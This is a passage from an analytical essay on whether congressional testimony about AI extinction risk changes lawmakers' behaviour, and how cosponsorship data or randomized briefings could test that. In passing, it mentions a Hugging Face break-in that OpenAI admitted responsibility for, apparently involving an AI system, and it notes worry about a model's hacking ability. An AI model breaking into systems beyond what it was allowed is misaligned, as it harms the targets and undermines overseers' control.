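Hearings may still have mattered by making it respectable to warn of human extinction from AI. A politician who did so in 2022 risked ridicule. By September 2026 he could point to professors, company executives and former employees who had given Congress the same warning, even if none of them had persuaded him and no vote had changed at the time.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, may be an example. At a House Oversight roundtable in April 2026, five months before Coxon's posts, he asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but asked the government to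 fund AI safety research seriously. Other members raised deepfakes, federal workers' use of chatbots and the energy that AI consumes. Nobody seems to have treated Crane's question as absurd. The timing suggests another cause, though, because the members were also worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Testimony can also supply ideas that members use later. Russell asked senators for a kill switch in July 2023, and Lieu and Moran proposed one three years later, days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in could have prompted them to act on an idea they may already have had from earlier discussion. However, the idea is much older than Russell's testimony, and Lieu, who has a computer science degree and had worried about AI for years, may not have needed Russell to suggest it.

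If hearings work this slowly, the lack of immediate votes is not a strong objection to them. But the theory is hard to refute, because almost any later bill would fit it. It would be more convincing if members who had heard the testimony acted sooner than similar members who had not.

### How to tell persuasion from justification

Votes before and after a hearing would be the simplest evidence, but Congress has not voted on a bill to prevent extinction from AI. The nearest major vote was in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote was about the power of the states, and it was too close to unanimous to show whether hearing the warnings affected how senators voted.

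Cosponsorship is more useful, because members add their names one at a time and Congress records the dates. A researcher could check whether senators who attended the July 2023 hearing supported bills on advanced AI sooner than colleagues of the same party and seniority. But the attendance list has only five senators, so one or two of them would decide the result. The five also chose to attend, so they may already have been more worried than their colleagues.

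Staff interviews could show when an office settled its position and which arguments it discussed. Former staff would probably speak more freely, though people often remember their reasons as better than they were. Dated drafts and memos would help, since a bill drafted before a hearing could not have been based on the testimony given there. No published study seems to have collected this evidence on AI extinction risk.

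A randomized experiment would be the strongest test, and researchers have run similar ones on other subjects. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators the results of a survey of their constituents, and those legislators were more likely to vote in line with local opinion. Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' cities were about ten percentage points more likely to adopt the policy. Both experiments suggest that politicians will act on new information, at least when it concerns their own voters or a cheap policy that works.

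A similar test on AI could offer briefings to half the members of Congress, chosen at random, and compare the two halves' cosponsorships a year later. Randomizing the witnesses, so that some members hear a worried laureate, some a skeptical one and some both, would also help show which cues matter. But Congress is small for an experiment. If about half of members would support a bill anyway, comparing two groups of 267 would reliably detect only an effect of about 12 percentage points or more, so the test could easily miss one as large as the effect in Brazil. Members would also talk to each other, which would make the groups more alike. State legislatures have more than 7,000 members in total and would be a better place to try it.
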